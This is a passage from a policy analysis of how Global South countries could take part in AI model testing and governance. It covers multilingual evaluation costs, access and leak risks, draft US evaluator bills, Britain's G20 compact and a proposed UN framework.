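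### Small groups or large ones?

*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, which Adan wrote for the research organisation GovAI shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit, sets out arguments for and against wider participation. One argument against is that a small group of similar countries can agree faster than a large and varied one. Another is that few countries host leading developers, so for now an agreement among those few might remove much of the risk, and others can join later. A global minimum tax, for example, began as a discussion within the OECD and the G20, and more than 130 countries eventually joined the plan.

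Adan thinks policymakers in rich countries underrate the case for including other countries early. AI gets cheaper and spreads, so most countries will eventually have to enforce whatever rules exist. One government that fails to stop the publication of a tool for designing biological weapons could endanger everyone. Countries that helped write an agreement are more likely to keep it, while those left out may join a rival coalition. Poorer countries also have expertise that richer ones lack, and it is unfair to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it.

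Podar, Baffour and colleagues add in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* that companies can exploit gaps between countries' rules. They compare AI with toxic waste, which rich countries shipped in the 1980s and 1990s to poorer ones with weaker environmental laws. An AI developer could similarly release a poorly tested product in a country where nobody can check it.

Some of Adan's historical examples are less convincing than the general argument. Two agreements, on investment and on counterfeit goods, failed in large part because of opposition among rich countries. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Adan instead suggests that the agreements failed because rich countries negotiated them without other countries. The warning about rival coalitions is better supported, since Chinese-led and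 US-led groups are now both working on AI standards. But China attended the Bletchley summit, and its rivalry with the United States might have produced two camps even with wider participation.

Both cases are about agreements between governments. A team in Nigeria can test a model in Hausa without waiting for Washington or Beijing to approve the questions, so the argument about speed hardly applies to testing. The argument about expertise is stronger for testing, because Kenya's tasks about mobile-money fraud exposed a weakness in Telugu. Testing could also give a country more influence in negotiations. Chaudhuri wrote in the Hindustan Times that India has a seat in most of the forums where standards are emerging, but that "a voice without evidence carries little weight".

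### Access to models, and the risk of leaks

Governments mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI (Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*). To check that data, governments would need to use the models themselves.

Each organisation with access to a model gives attackers another target. Suppose each one has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year. With ten organisations, the chance of at least one leak that year is 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and with 50 it is 39.5 per cent. If a leak includes the model's weights, nobody can undo it.

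The damage from a security breach depends on what the organisation holds. A US Senate bill from 2025 would make developers hand over code, training data and model weights to the Department of Energy on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A government store of several companies' weights would be a very attractive target. An evaluator who sends prompts to a developer's servers never holds the weights, and if the model is already on sale, the evaluator gets only what a customer could buy.

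Most multilingual testing could therefore expand with little added risk of leaks, especially if a safe harbour protected testers' accounts. The objection about leaks is much stronger for unreleased models and white-box access. It justifies keeping such work to a few secure sites, but evaluators from many countries could share a site. Someone would still have to decide who gets in, and at present that is the developer or the US government.

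### What would it cost?

The wages, working times and price per answer in this example are assumed. An institute tests five models in ten languages, with 500 prompts in each language. Each model answers every prompt three times, giving 75,000 answers, and running the models and an automated judge costs 10 cents per answer. Two native speakers also read one of each model's three answers to every prompt, which takes each of them three minutes per answer. Writing and checking a prompt takes half an hour. The native speakers who do this work earn $25 an hour, and five permanent staff cost $120,000 each per year.

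The first round takes three months. In a full year, the institute tests 20 newly released models and replaces all its prompts once, so that developers can't train on them.

| Cost | One round, five models | One year, 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking 5,000 prompts | $62,500 | $62,500 |
| Running the models and the automated judge | $7,500 | $30,000 |
| Native speakers' reading | $62,500 | $250,000 |
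| Permanent staff | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| **Total** | **$282,500** | **$942,500** |

Permanent staff account for 64 per cent of the annual cost, native speakers for 33 per cent and computing for 3 per cent. If native speakers cost twice as much, they would cost slightly more than the permanent staff. Computing would have to cost 20 times as much, or $2 per answer, to match the staff. The free credits that companies give researchers would therefore cover only the computing, and the institute would still need funding for salaries every year.

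Long tests of AI agents can cost much more. GPT-6.2 Astra used about $50 of tokens to complete AISI's hardest hacking test. If each of the 156 tasks in the Network's agent exercise cost that much, one attempt at every task in ten languages would cost $78,000 per model, or $1.56 million for 20 models, which is more than everything else in the example combined. But the Network's fraud tasks are much shorter than a hacking test, and few evaluators would need to repeat a long hacking test in ten languages.

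A programme costing $942,500 a year would take about 1 per cent of AISI's budget and 9 per cent of the roughly $10 million CAISI has for 2026. A draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Either institute could pay for the programme without giving up much else. Ten countries sharing the cost equally would each pay about $94,000.

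For a poor country, the better objection is that the money for model testing could do more good elsewhere. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. A government without such a team might sensibly pay for one before model testing. Sharing the cost of testing makes it easier to pay for both.

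### Would severe risks get less attention?

At the launch of a research network in New Delhi in February 2026, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, argued that AI safety should also cover environmental harm, bias and misinformation, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). If an institute took on all these subjects without adding staff, it would have less time for the risks of biological weapons and loss of control. This concern is reasonable because the AI summits' agendas have already broadened as more countries joined.

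But much of the additional work requires different people. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said at the same event that in some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot could miss an emergency as a result. A midwife who speaks the language is best placed to write a test for this, and having her do so would not take a researcher away from studying biological weapons. In the Network's agent exercise, Kenya's ten tasks were only 6 per cent of the total and concerned fraud, which the exercise already covered.

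Dilution is more likely when all participants share one budget, or when one short declaration has to satisfy a hundred governments. An institute could guard against it by reserving some staff for the most severe risks and letting new participants set priorities for the rest. This would fit Adan and colleagues' condition that each participant lead work on at least one type of harm.

### Would local tests make results impossible to compare?

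In November 2026 the UN panel recommended writing test questions with native speakers, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the panel's short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. But the Network's experience with bad translations supports the recommendation.

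If every country writes its own questions and scoring rules, however, a score of 80 in one country may mean something different from a score of 80 in another. Developers could also advertise whichever result looks best. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, an Indian university, warned at the New Delhi launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and should coordinate rather than compete.

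Educational testers already partly solve this problem by putting some of the same questions in different exams. Two countries could each use 100 shared questions and 400 local ones. If a model did equally well on the shared questions in both countries but much worse on one country's local questions, evaluators would know to investigate whether the model had a weakness specific to that country or the local questions were unusually hard. Native speakers would also need to check that the shared questions kept their meaning in translation.

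UN Secretary-General António Guterres has suggested something similar, with comparable assessments and common terms but no single approach for every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Common reporting rules would be a good start, because countries can agree to publish the model version, the settings and the judge's error rate without agreeing on what counts as an offensive answer.

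### Would developers leave countries that insist on testing?

A legal right to test could lead a developer to keep its product out of the country, and local users would lose a useful tool. The EU's experience doesn't yet show how likely this is. Claude Mythos Preview was not on the EU market in April, but Anthropic had limited it to about 50 companies worldwide, so EU law may not have been the reason.

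The threat to leave is more serious for small countries, because a developer loses much less by leaving Barbados than by leaving the EU. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that small states often can't influence rules that concern them, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*. She also agreed that governments should be able to urgently cut off access to a model.

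Small countries would have more bargaining power as a group. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that developers should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets, dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government had signed the Call, up from six at its launch. If all their countries adopted this condition, a developer that refused it would lose far more than it would by leaving one small country.

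A government can also require tests only for the AI systems it buys. A developer that refuses loses the contract, but the public can still use its products. This would do little about a model that criminals use, but it needs no international agreement, and a health ministry could start with its next purchase.

### Research networks and Voice of India

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched at the New Delhi event, though it appeared in the programme as the Global South AI Safety Research Network. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center for AI Governance. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She wants independent organisations to supply some of the missing evidence.

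The network planned five projects for its first year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance for government buyers, better evaluation methods (including a study of effects on jobs), and tests of AI for health workers. These projects would give members some say in how evaluations are designed, since they choose which harms to study and which methods to use. The guidance for buyers could matter most, because it would give officials a way to act on a bad result.

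The network has no legal power to make a developer cooperate. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Money is also a problem, because the investment in infrastructure that Microsoft promised would help members run more tests but might make them dependent on a company whose products they need to assess. Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's work on responsible AI, questioned how projects that rely on local communities could cover thousands of languages and still last.

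Voice of India is closer to a working test service. Business Standard reported that Josh Talks AI and AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, launched it to test AI systems in Indian languages, accents and dialects. It tests the models inside a product, then the whole product under real conditions, and then the product again while people are using it. One of its first benchmarks covers banking tasks, so a bank could compare products without relying on the sellers' figures.

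The last of these stages is the most unusual, because most tests in this field happen once, around a model's release. But Voice of India mainly measures whether AI works well for Indian users, and a voice assistant that understands every Indian accent could still help someone plan an attack. The platform therefore covers only part of the work that India's delayed safety institute would do, and it can't demand access to an unreleased model.

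### Government evaluators inside US companies

The SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would rely on independent organisations for the testing. In the July version of FRONTIER, a Commerce Department official would license these organisations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

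Anthropic has pitched its own draft bill. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would create a legal duty to accept outside evaluation, but evaluators would still have a reason to please the developers paying them, which government employees would not have.

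Government evaluators would solve the problem of access more completely than any voluntary agreement, provided there were enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this staffing problem about another proposed framework, which would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would delay releases without learning much about the models. The institute also suggests that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

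Wider participation may also face a constitutional obstacle. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the access Anthropic's draft would give auditors raises problems under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The same question could arise for government evaluators who work inside a company permanently.

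None of these bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Some outside checks may come sooner, because the White House's AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe no provision for foreign evaluators in the three bills. The US government would gain most, and AISI or Kenya's institute would learn of a danger only if US officials or the developer chose to tell them.

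### Britain's plan for the G20

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree on what he calls the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists four safeguards: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and protection against misuse. AISI is due to propose standards before this month's G20 summit in Miami.

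The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). It covers 97 countries, including those represented only through the two unions, compared with 35 in the Network. Its members include China, India and Brazil, none of which belongs to the Network. But the African Union has one seat for 55 countries, and most small states in Asia, Latin America and the Pacific have no seat.

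ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that Burnham's precedent is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it set up small working groups to draft principles that each country then applied. This approach could combine the speed of a small group with the wider support of a large one. It would help excluded countries only if they could influence the drafts before the working groups finished them.

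Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* relays in Greek Politico's account of several obstacles to the plan. The United States and China would have to agree, and either could resist binding rules. The leaders would not adopt the compact until they meet in Manchester in November 2027, although Burnham has told members of parliament that this would be too late. The principles are also unsettled. Politico lists the fourth as making the most of AI's benefits, while EconoTimes lists it as protection against misuse.

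Some people close to the talks favour a "coalition of the willing" if the largest powers refuse. Britain had already said in April that it would work with France, Germany, Canada and other "middle powers" on AI security (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Such a group could share tests and set common conditions for the products its members buy, but it could not order US developers to provide unreleased models.

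Britain may have to wait for stronger powers, because the government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Meanwhile, AISI would keep testing models with the developers' permission. A domestic law could give it firmer access, at least to models sold in Britain, without the consent of the 20 other G20 members.

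### The UN framework and regional institutes

Guterres made the broadest proposal on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He asked governments to create, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with coordinated testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight of the most advanced models. Countries would use the framework as a guide when they built their own safety institutions. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

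A voluntary framework would be most useful to governments that are just starting. They could copy its definitions, reporting rules and test methods instead of developing their own, and every UN member could take part in the discussion. According to Guterres, 111 countries at the UN's July dialogue on AI governance had not taken part in such discussions before. But the framework would not require developers to show anyone their models, and Guterres won't be in office to promote it after the end of December.

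The UN Secretary-General has also proposed a global AI fund, with a target of $3 billion (Mediafax's *Secretarul general al ONU solicită 3 miliarde*). The money would go to skills, data and computing power, and in Barbados he added local safety testing to that list. If the fund reached its target, spending 1 per cent on testing would pay for about 30 programmes like the one in the cost example for a year. Without permanent funding, they would then face the same problem as the African projects that ran on temporary credits.

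McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects that the UN relies on private companies for much of the investment it wants in poorer countries, which could make those countries more dependent on the companies. The objection applies most clearly to donated computing and much less to salaries for local evaluators, which were the largest cost in the example. A fund could reduce this risk further by letting the evaluators choose which models to test and whose servers to use.

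Regional institutes would be a practical way to spend such money. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems* (2025), Guterres mentioned shared regional centres as one way to build AI capacity, and the UN now supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions. These centres have a broader purpose than safety testing, but some could take on that work. The EU's AI Office already works for 27 countries, which gives it more staff than most of them could afford alone and a large market to bargain with.

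An African institute could cover many languages at a modest cost. In the cost example, costs other than permanent staff come to about $34,000 a year per language. Masakhane's African Language Hub works on about 50 languages, and testing in all of them would cost about $2.3 million a year if the same five staff could manage it. But Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, so governments would have to agree on which to test first, where to put the institute and who would pay for it. They would also have to negotiate with developers for early access, as AISI does, or limit the institute to released and open-weight models.
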